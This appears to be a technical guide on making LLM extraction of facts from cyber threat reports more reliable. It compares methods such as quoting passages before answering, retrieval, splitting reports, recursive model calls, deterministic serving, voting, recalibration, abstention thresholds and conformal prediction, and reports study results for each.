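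The answer affects how much work the team has to do. If difficulty is the only cause, the team may be able to correct the model's confidence using short, hard passages, which take less work to label. If length has its own effect, the team needs reference answers for long reports. In the meantime, it can measure overconfidence for each range of report lengths. This shows whether a cut-off chosen on short reports is safe for long ones, although it doesn't reveal the cause.

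### Whether current models guess or decline

Guessing is closely related to overconfidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they answer wrongly when they could have declined. In late 2026, this rate differed widely between leading models.

These questions involve no document, so the rates can't show how often a model would fill in a field when a threat report doesn't give the answer, or whether it would do so more often for longer reports. A team should therefore include reports that mention no exploited flaw in every length band and count how often its own model names one anyway.

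## Reducing errors by changing what the model reads

Solved examples, fine-tuning and prompts for longer reasoning brought small or mixed gains in the tests so far. A team can instead have the model answer from less text. The three-version test described earlier measures the gap between the model's accuracy on the relevant passages alone and its accuracy on the full report. A method that always picked the right passages would close that gap, but real methods pick some wrong ones and gain less. If the gap on a team's own reports is only 2 or 3 points, the methods below are probably not worth the work.

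### Quoting the relevant passages first

The simplest method takes two requests and no extra software:

1. Give the model the whole report and the question, and have it copy out every passage that bears on the question.
2. Start a new request that contains only those passages and the question, and have the model answer from them.

The second request has to be separate from the first, because if the model quotes and answers in the same reply, the whole report is still in its context when it answers.

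Du and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B on school maths problems, with essays as filler between the problem and the question. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Tokens of filler | Answering directly | Copying first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

The gain reached 31 points with the most filler. Copying also added nearly 6 points with no filler, so part of the benefit is unrelated to length.

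GPT-4o gained much less. It took two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, in which the model has to find the answer in one or more of many documents. Each cell gives accuracy when answering directly, then when copying first:

| Input (tokens) | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 90.4 → 92.2 | 71.2 → 73.2 |
| 8,000 | 87.2 → 89.8 | 71.4 → 74.0 |
| 16,000 | 88.8 → 89.8 | 69.4 → 72.8 |
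| 32,000 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 68.4 → 72.4 |
| 64,000 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 67.0 → 70.6 |
| 128,000 | 88.2 → 88.2 | 63.2 → 65.4 |

At 4,000 tokens, close to the length of an average threat report, the gain is about 2 points on each task. If the method worked only by shortening the input, the gain should grow with length, but it is no larger at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. Perhaps GPT-4o also copied the wrong passages more often when it had more to choose from.

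This method fails mainly when the model copies the wrong passages. Du and colleagues left the small open models out of the RULER results because failed copying made them score worse than when they answered directly. Mistral's large gain came from problems where all the evidence was in one block at the start, so a team running a small model on its own computers has little reason to expect the same gain on threat reports.

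For a threat report, the first request should also ask for the heading or sentence that shows which attack each passage is about. Otherwise the second request may include a CVE number without the heading "Earlier campaigns" that appeared above it in the report.

### Retrieving only some passages

With retrieval, software picks the passages and the model never sees the rest:

1. Cut the report into passages of a few hundred tokens.
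2. Convert each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. Rank the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, and keep the top few.
4. Give those to the model in the order in which they appear in the report.

The order of retrieved passages matters. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which giving the model retrieved passages worked better than giving it the full document, once the passages were in their original order.

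Older comparisons between retrieval and reading the whole document had mixed results. The same paper describes one in which Llama 2 with retrieval and a 4,000-token window matched a version that read the full document in a 16,000-token window. In another, GPT-4 did better on several benchmarks with whole documents than with retrieval, though it processed far more tokens. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) notes that recent studies still contradict one another.

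Retrieval with fixed steps does badly on long, structured documents. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on clinical trial protocols with a median length of 122 pages. Each model worked once with fixed retrieval and once as an agent that could search the file, open pages and run code. When extracting the rules for who may join a trial, nine of the ten models scored 14 to 56 F1 points higher as agents. The exception was GPT-4o, which often produced no usable output as an agent. These rules typically run over four pages, so fixed retrieval, which returns a few separate passages, can easily miss some.

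Agents that choose what to read can also beat a model that reads everything. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long inputs as files and let the model search them. Compared with reading the full input, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores on seven benchmarks by −0.4 to +40.0 points and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1.0 to 30.9 points.

The largest gains should be treated with some caution, because some of the inputs had 500,000 tokens or more and Opus 4.5 can take in only 200,000. Some of these benchmarks are also easy for an agent, because a text search can find a hidden sentence in a file of any size. Belcak and colleagues call a context of 16,000 to 50,000 tokens short, so even the longest threat report in the collection is short by their definition.

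They also found that keeping everything the models had read helped in one test, which required combining facts from up to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Both models lost between 1.3 and 3.7 points when they replaced their earlier reading with a summary whenever it grew too long.

A model can find the right page and still give a wrong answer. In Lin and colleagues' tests, six of the seven strongest models opened about 85% or more of the pages that held the evidence. But in 88% of the failed runs on the rules for joining a trial, the model found a rule and copied it inexactly. Across roughly 36,000 rules, the nine models in the main test changed 308 numbers and 167 comparison signs, such as turning "at least 100 metres" into "more than 100 metres". These changes are rare, but each one can alter who gets into a trial.

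The agents also linked facts to the wrong items. The best F1 for the outcomes a trial measures was 67%, and it fell to 59% when each outcome also had to be listed under the right objective. A model can make the same kind of error by assigning a flaw to the wrong attack, even when its input includes the right page.

### Splitting the report and merging the answers

Splitting has the model read the whole report one part at a time. Software cuts the report into parts, the model answers the same question about each part, and a final step merges the answers.

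The longest threat report in the collection has 27,794 tokens, which makes seven parts of up to 4,000. Suppose one part describes the attack and the other six are background. The right answer for those six is an empty field, but the model sometimes names a group anyway. If it does so 5% of the time, and independently for each part, the chance of at least one false name is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

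About 26% of such reports would therefore have a false group name before the merge. The models that Mezzi and colleagues tested named the wrong group in roughly 12% of full reports. To match that rate if the merge corrected no errors, the model could give a false name for only about 2% of the background parts. Smaller parts make the problem worse unless they also make the model more accurate. With fourteen parts of 2,000 tokens and the same 5% error rate, 49% of reports would have at least one false name.

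The real error rate may well be higher than 5%, because splitting separates a statement from the passage that qualifies it. One part might end with "Two years earlier, the group ran a different operation", and the next begin with "It exploited CVE-2014-6321". A model given only the second part would probably include that flaw by mistake, because nothing in the text it receives links the flaw to the earlier operation.

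The software can help reduce errors by cutting at headings, repeating the report's title and the current heading at the top of each part, and overlapping neighbouring parts by a paragraph. It can also pass notes from one part to the next, though an early mistake in the notes may affect every later part.

Another option is to combine fragments with the full text. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extracted the steps of an attack from threat reports, along with what each step requires and makes possible. For every step, the model got a retrieved fragment in one request and the complete report in another. The framework then merged the results, favouring findings that both supported. On four reports, its F1 was 94.5%, compared with 47.4% for GPT-4.1 and 51.3% for GPT-5.2 when they did everything in one request.

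Hou and colleagues did not test the system without the fragments, so we can't tell whether the fragments caused that gain. Removing a fixed list of step types cut F1 to 57.9%, and removing a stage that repaired errors cut it to 79.9%. The system also scored higher on the four reports than on all 20 reports in the study, where F1 averaged 80.9%.

### Requiring a quotation for every item

The merge is a good place to check the answers against the report:

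1. For each item, the model must supply a word-for-word quotation and say where in the report it stands.
2. Software searches the report for the quotation. It flags the item if the quotation isn't there, or if a listed CVE number isn't in the quotation.
3. Software combines duplicates, using a list of aliases for group names.
4. If the parts disagree about a field that can have only one answer, a new request shows the model all the quotations with their headings and surrounding paragraphs. The model picks one or leaves the field empty.

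The second step catches invented items and miscopied numbers. Models make few of these errors on threat reports, since nearly all the wrong CVE numbers in Qian's tests did appear in the text. The quotation is still useful because the analyst can use it to go straight to the passage.

The quotation check can't catch a real quotation about the wrong attack. One of Hou and colleagues' reports, on the Sodinokibi ransomware, covers several groups that broke in by different methods at different times. The researchers' system gave victims of separate incidents the same label, then combined an intrusion through an IT service provider, another through remote-desktop passwords, and a local exploit into a single attack. Each step could pass the check because the report supports it, but the report never describes the steps as one attack.

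The check can also flag correct answers when software extracts a file's text incorrectly. Relevant text was missing or garbled after extraction in up to 31.5% of Lin and colleagues' PDFs, depending on the task. Sending flagged items to a person is safer than deleting them.

A stricter check has a model compare the finished answers with the source. Lin and colleagues gave a fresh session the trial protocol and the answers, and had it list errors with page numbers and corrections. The original agent then fixed the errors, in at most two rounds. With Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run locally, F1 rose from 72.2% to 82.3% on the rules for joining a trial and from 62.0% to 65.5% on measured outcomes.

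The audit also covered the disease under study, but F1 for that field stayed at 77.5%. When the model made a mistake there, it often named the wrong condition, which is similar to naming a background group in a threat report. The audit seems to be much better at correcting copying errors than wrong choices between plausible names.

A patching team could ask for two quotations per flaw, one that names the flaw and one that links it to the attack. Software can't judge whether the second quotation supports that link, but an analyst can read the two sentences in a few seconds.

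### Letting the model call itself on parts of the document

In the methods so far, people decide how to divide the work. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave that decision to the model:

1. Software stores the document as a variable in a programming environment. The model gets the question, the document's length and instructions for reaching the text.
2. The model writes code that looks at samples, searches for words or cuts the text into pieces.
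3. The code sends pieces to a second model, or to another copy of the same one, and stores the replies.
4. The first model reads short extracts of the results, writes more code if necessary and returns an answer.

They tested GPT-5 in this role, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini reading the pieces. Scores are in per cent:

| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 reading directly | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
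| Questions about a code base | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 | 62 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 91 |
| Labelling and counting items (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44 | 56 |
| Finding pairs of items (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 58 |

The last two rows are better comparisons than the first two, where some or all of the inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read directly. The gain on OOLONG amounts to about six questions out of 50 and could be partly chance, but the gain on pairs is far too large for that. Recursion roughly tripled the average cost on OOLONG, from $0.14 to $0.43 per question, and doubled it on pairs.

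Recursion beat direct reading consistently only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. Most threat reports are much shorter than that.

A replication found cases where reading the whole document was better. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, used two open models and also let the called models make further calls of their own, which adds a second level:

| Task | Model | Direct | One level | Two levels |
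|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one phrase | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Each score comes from one run of 20 questions, so a fall from 100% to 85% is a difference of only three questions. DeepSeek scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, even though it had found answers. Its apparent gain from recursion is therefore weak evidence of better reading. Kimi K2's loss of 27 points on OOLONG is more informative. Those inputs had at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length of the ones Zhang and colleagues used, which may partly explain why direct reading did so well.

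Recursion is also slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase directly, 89 seconds with one level of calls and 345 seconds with two. In one of the slow runs, the task was to find the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, but the model answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which came from its training data. On a threat report, the same failure would make the model list flaws that a group is known for exploiting but that are not in the report.

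The effect of extra levels depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's score on pairs rose from 58% with one level to 76% with three. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48% with one level to 26% with two, below the 36% it scored by reading directly. Its code often contained syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

### Reading more only when needed

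A system can also start with a little text and add more when the model seems unsure. *UT-ACA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks for this at every token of the answer. A small trained detector estimates whether the model has enough text to support the token it has just chosen. If not, the software discards the token, gives the model more of the document and has it choose again.

On invented biographies, this method reached 99.1% accuracy while retrieving an average of 29 tokens of text. Retrieving a fixed 32 tokens gave 91.4%, and a fixed 48 gave 99.8%. The method does reduce the amount of text retrieved, but these were easy questions about made-up people. The detector also needs access to the model's internal states, so it works only with a model that the team runs itself.

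With a commercial model, a team can do something similar for whole questions. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes systems that try retrieval first and send the full document only if the retrieved passages aren't enough. The weak point is deciding when they aren't. In the legal test described earlier, models still answered about a quarter of the questions when the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. A system that sends the full document only when the model declines to answer would not send it in those cases.

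### Which questions need the whole report

*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) offers a simple rule. Retrieval suits questions whose evidence is in a few places, provided the search is accurate, and full reading suits questions whose evidence is spread evenly. For a threat report, that works out roughly as follows:

| Question | What the model should read |
|---|---|
| What web address did the malware contact? | A few retrieved passages |
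| How many separate campaigns does the report describe? | The whole report |
| Which flaws belong to this attack and which to earlier ones? | The whole report |
| Do the summary and the technical section give different start dates? | The whole report |

If the search misses one item, the count will be wrong, and if it returns only one of two contradictory statements, the model can't detect the contradiction. The flaw field should be empty for more than half the campaigns in the collection, but confirming that a field should be empty requires the whole report, because a few passages can't show that the rest mentions no exploited flaw.

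A report can be split across several requests. For a folder of reports, software can have the model label each item separately, and the software can then count the labels. For a single report of 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, it is simpler to send the whole text and ask for the relevant quotations first. Splitting a report that short gives the model more chances to produce a false name and barely reduces how much it reads at once.

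## Making answers repeatable and deciding which to trust

Even when a model is given the right text, its answer may change from one run to the next, and the answer may be wrong. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. For example, a team can make every answer repeatable by saving the model's first reply and returning it whenever someone asks the same question about the same report. But if that reply identifies the wrong flaw in the report, everyone who asks will get the same wrong answer.

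### Deterministic serving

With deterministic serving, the model computes the same reply each time it runs a given prompt, because the software adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. The model runs more slowly because that order isn't the fastest for every batch.

Estimates of how much deterministic mode slows a system vary widely. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 requests to a small model took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds in deterministic mode, or 42 after the researchers improved one part of the calculation. In *EigenAI* (2026), the developers of another system report that replies took only about 1.8% longer. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a deterministic mode cut a busy server's output by up to 74%. A deterministic request can also slow the ordinary requests processed with it. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding one deterministic request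 to ten ordinary ones cut the whole batch's output by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues recover part of the lost speed by having the model process each prompt alone and then padding every batch to the same size with dummy requests. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the usual deterministic mode. The padding wastes computation when the server has few requests, so the method suits a team that processes a large folder of reports overnight.

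A team that runs an open model can already serve it deterministically with SGLang or vLLM, another widely used serving program. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the vLLM mode is still in beta, but its developers have tested it on many open models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss.

The modes don't work equally well on every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether token scores stayed identical when the server handled the same text in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, when one of the two programs tested for part of the calculation was used, only 193 of 296 pairs matched when the batch changed, and none of 90 matched when the software cut the prompt into different chunks. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models. A mismatch changes the answer only if two tokens are nearly tied,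 but a team should still choose a model from the list and rerun some of its own reports while the server is busy.

Users of commercial models get weaker guarantees of repeatability. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, and neither it nor Google Cloud guarantees that a fixed seed will give the same answer. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a team that sets the temperature to zero there may wrongly think this has removed the randomness.

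Deterministic serving is most useful for testing. If a tester changes one sentence of the prompt and the answer changes, the server's load can't be the reason. But deterministic serving doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, and it can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives two possible flaws almost equal probability. At temperature zero, a deterministic server returns the same one every time, so measuring confidence by agreement between runs gives a score of 1. To keep the uncertainty visible, the team can use a temperature above zero and several fixed seeds. Each seed gives a repeatable answer, and the differences between seeds show how uncertain the model is.

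### Voting over several runs

Voting makes use of the variation between runs. The team runs the same request several times and keeps the most common answer. If each of five runs independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

Real gains are smaller because runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model always gets the same 80 out of 100 reports right and the same 20 wrong. One run scores 80%, and so does a vote over any number of runs. Voting lowers accuracy on a report that the model gets right only 30% of the time, because a majority of five runs is right 16% of the time.

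A tester can estimate the gain from three votes by running a labelled set just twice. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that if $m$ is the accuracy of one run and $b$ is the share of items that both runs get right, the accuracy of three votes lies between

$$b + \frac{2(m-b)^2}{1-m} \quad\text{and}\quad 3b - \frac{2b^2}{m}$$

These three models all have an accuracy of 80% on a single run:

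| Both runs right | One run right | Both runs wrong | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 32% | 4% | 89.6% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 80.0% to 87.5% |
| 76% | 8% | 16% | 77.6% to 83.6% |

The first row shows what independent runs would give if all reports were equally hard. Three votes are certain to beat one run only if items with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as items with two wrong answers. Liu's formulas are for questions with two possible answers. When the answer is a CVE number, the lower limit still holds, but the upper one doesn't, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ. A small labelled set adds sampling error to both limits.

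Researchers have measured only small gains on documents. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, voting over three identical requests changed four models' accuracy on contract questions by −0.40 to +0.41 percentage points. Voting over three varied requests added 0.19 to 1.11 points. With only 30 items, none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, tested voting on longer documents, averaging about 3,600 to 18,400 words depending on the dataset. They took eight samples per question from each of eight models. Voting was significantly better than a single answer in only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. On one set of questions, voting raised GPT-4o's score from 48.2 to 51.5 points.

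Byerly and Khashabi blame position bias, a model's tendency to rely too much on certain parts of the input. If a model favours the beginning of a document, all eight samples share that bias, so voting doesn't correct the mistake. For example, if a threat report opens with the group's earlier campaigns, every run might give a flaw from that section as its answer.

The study compared single answers generated at temperature zero with eight samples generated at temperature 1, so some of the losses may come from the higher temperature. It also used a real vote on only one of the seven datasets. On the others, GPT-4o picked the best of the eight replies. The study is good evidence that sampling more answers rarely helps on long documents, but weaker evidence that position bias is the reason.

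Polling different models doesn't necessarily avoid shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one of the models answered correctly for 98.4% of questions. The vote did worse than the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it counted every model's answer equally, including those of weaker models.

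Adding votes can't correct a decision that the model usually gets wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran one model nine times as a judge of coding work, and the model was wrong in most runs on 19.8% of the decisions. On these, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, because the same nine runs determined which decisions were in this group. A team is therefore better off treating a split vote as a reason to check the report than letting the majority decide the answer.

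### Recalibration on labelled answers

If a model is regularly too confident, a tester can correct its confidence without changing its answers. The tester collects answers that people have marked right or wrong, fits a rule that turns the model's confidence into the observed accuracy, and applies the rule to new answers. Three methods are common:

| Method | What the tester fits | What it needs |
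|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number, which divides the model's raw scores | Token scores or probabilities (a rough version works on any confidence figure) |
| Platt scaling | An S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers | Any confidence figure |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down | Any confidence figure, and more labelled answers |

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the temperature setting, but it changes only the confidence, not the choice of tokens. For a single confidence $c$, it raises the odds $c/(1-c)$ to the power $1/T$. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 0.81. However large $T$ is, the result stays above 0.5. This version of temperature scaling therefore couldn't correct the models in Qian's tests, which were often over 80% confident and right less than a third of the time.

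Platt scaling can, because its second number moves the whole curve up or down. If $s$ is the confidence or another score, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where the tester chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the labelled answers. Isotonic regression can follow a more irregular pattern, but with few labelled answers it also follows chance. With only a hundred or so, Platt scaling is the safer choice.

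Wang and colleagues tried all three in their study of social science measurement, in which models rated sentences for qualities such as politeness. They fitted each correction on 1,000 labelled items per dataset. Each cell gives the ECE and then the Brier score for confidence figures that the models stated themselves:

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
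|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.16 |

Temperature scaling did worst on both measures. Its Brier score of 0.25 is what a confidence of 0.5 for every answer would get, so it may have lowered the confidence scores as far as it could. Wang and colleagues still prefer it because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, though Platt scaling does too as long as its curve rises.

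They also found that after Platt scaling or isotonic regression, nearly all answers had a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy. This gives a low ECE but doesn't help a team decide which answers to check. Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original confidence scores didn't.

A correction fitted on short reports, or a cut-off chosen on them, fails on long ones if accuracy falls more than confidence does. Tests without documents show how much the necessary correction can vary. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer factual questions from memory. It was right 35% of the time on a hard set, with an ECE of 0.45, and 90% of the time on an easy set, with an ECE of 0.07. A correction fitted on the easy questions would change little, so most of the calibration error on the hard ones would remain. A team should therefore fit the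 correction, or at least check it, on reports as long as those the model will read.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can also try to fix the problem during training. If a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a guess costs nothing and the confidence it states makes no difference. A reward can instead subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $c$, the expected reward is

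$$p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right]$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 60%, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and a confidence of 1 earns 0.20. The highest average reward is $p^2$, so the model still gains by being right more often.

Training can improve calibration, but the improvement may not carry over to other material. In a review of earlier work, Chhikara notes that such training reduces ECE but remains sensitive to changes in the data. A model trained this way on short questions could therefore still be overconfident on reports.

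Wang and colleagues (2026) used a related method without a reward. They converted each pair of a large model's rating and stated confidence into a probability distribution over the possible ratings, then trained a small classifier to reproduce these distributions. This cut ECE by 43% and the Brier score by 34% on average. But a 43% cut from 0.44 would leave an ECE of 0.25, far above what Platt scaling achieved in the same study. The small classifier only rates sentences, so it can't replace a model that extracts facts from reports.

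### Sending doubtful items to a person

Abstention means the system declines to answer, or passes an item to a person, when confidence is too low. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 items and 700 pass the confidence threshold. If 5% of those 700 are wrong, 35 errors get through and the other 300 items go to a person.

Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how many of the 300 items are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the threshold caught 165 of the errors, and the person also has to check 135 items that were right. A stricter threshold would let fewer errors through but send more right answers for checking. Neither threshold helps with flaws the model never listed, because they have no confidence figure and nobody sees them.

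To choose a threshold, the tester sorts labelled answers by confidence and finds the lowest threshold above which the error rate is acceptable. The tester then needs to check the error rate on new answers, because the threshold that looks best on one set does so partly by chance.

The check needs more answers than people might expect. Suppose a person examines 60 accepted items and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

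$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

The sample therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 5%, or 35 errors in 700 items. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of $n$ items contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 items without an error. The items should be a random sample of those accepted, preferably from different reports, since errors tend to cluster within a report.

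Discarding answers below a confidence threshold can also distort results calculated from the rest. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate sentences from US central bank minutes, then measured how strongly the bank's stance followed changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with all of the model's ratings. When they kept only the ratings with a confidence above 90 out of 100, the slope fell to 0.026, further from the human result. Counts of how often attackers use each method could be distorted in the same way if the threshold removes more cases of one method than of another.

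### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence figures into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For a threat report with one main flaw, it could work like this:

1. Software lists every CVE number in the report, plus "none", and the model gives each a confidence.
2. The tester does this for 99 labelled reports and notes the confidence the model gave to the right answer in each.
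3. To be right at least 90% of the time, the tester sorts these 99 figures from high to low and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new report, the system keeps every candidate whose confidence is at or above the cut-off.

If the set contains exactly one flaw, the system can accept it. Otherwise, the report goes to a person. With $n$ labelled reports and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is figure number $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The method doesn't need a well-calibrated model, and poor confidence figures only make the sets larger.

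The guarantee requires the labelled and new reports to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it would be if they were all drawn at random from one pool. Labelling short reports and then processing long ones breaks this assumption. A new supplier of reports or a change in how attackers work can also break it.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all reports. If two thirds of the reports are short and their sets are right 98% of the time, the sets for the long ones could be right only 74% of the time. The sets with a single flaw, which no person checks, could also be right less than 90% of the time. Setting a separate cut-off for each length band gives a guarantee for each band, but the tester should still measure the error rate of the single-flaw sets.

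### Letting the model decide when to abstain

Telling the model to leave a field blank when it is unsure would be simpler, but this works only if the model's actions follow its confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models' actions often don't. The study measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then put them in situations where they had to act on it.

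In one experiment, models estimated the probability of future events and then bet on them at the odds of a forecasting site. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own estimate favoured, and the GPT models bet against their estimates more often than not. Most models could bet sensibly on a coin toss, so a failure to understand betting doesn't explain this. Seeing the site's odds may have changed the models' estimates, but moving partway towards the odds would only have made the bets smaller, without changing which side they were on.

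In a second experiment, closer to abstention, models answered trivia questions and were told to use a search tool only when unsure. Pal and colleagues measured how closely the decision to answer without searching followed confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none. Most results were positive but well below 1. For Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities, they were close to zero.

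In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in and defended doubtful ones, though GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were more consistent than the rest. An analyst therefore can't learn much about an answer by challenging it and seeing whether the model backs down.

Better calibration hardly predicted more consistent behaviour. The average correlation between the two was 0.17, a rough figure based on only seven models. A team therefore can't assume that a model with well-calibrated confidence will leave the right fields blank.

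How a question is asked also affects how often a model leaves it unanswered. In Chhikara's tests, GPT-4o left 7.9% of the hard questions unanswered when it had to write the answer itself, but only 0.02% when it could choose from four options. A form with a fixed list of attack methods may discourage blanks in the same way, so the list should include "not stated".

It is safer to have software decide which answers to trust. The model fills in every field, the system obtains a confidence for each answer separately, and the software applies the threshold. The team can then change the threshold without changing the prompt, and it still has the answers that scored too low. If the model leaves fields blank on its own, the tester should count those blanks separately and have a person read some of the reports they came from.
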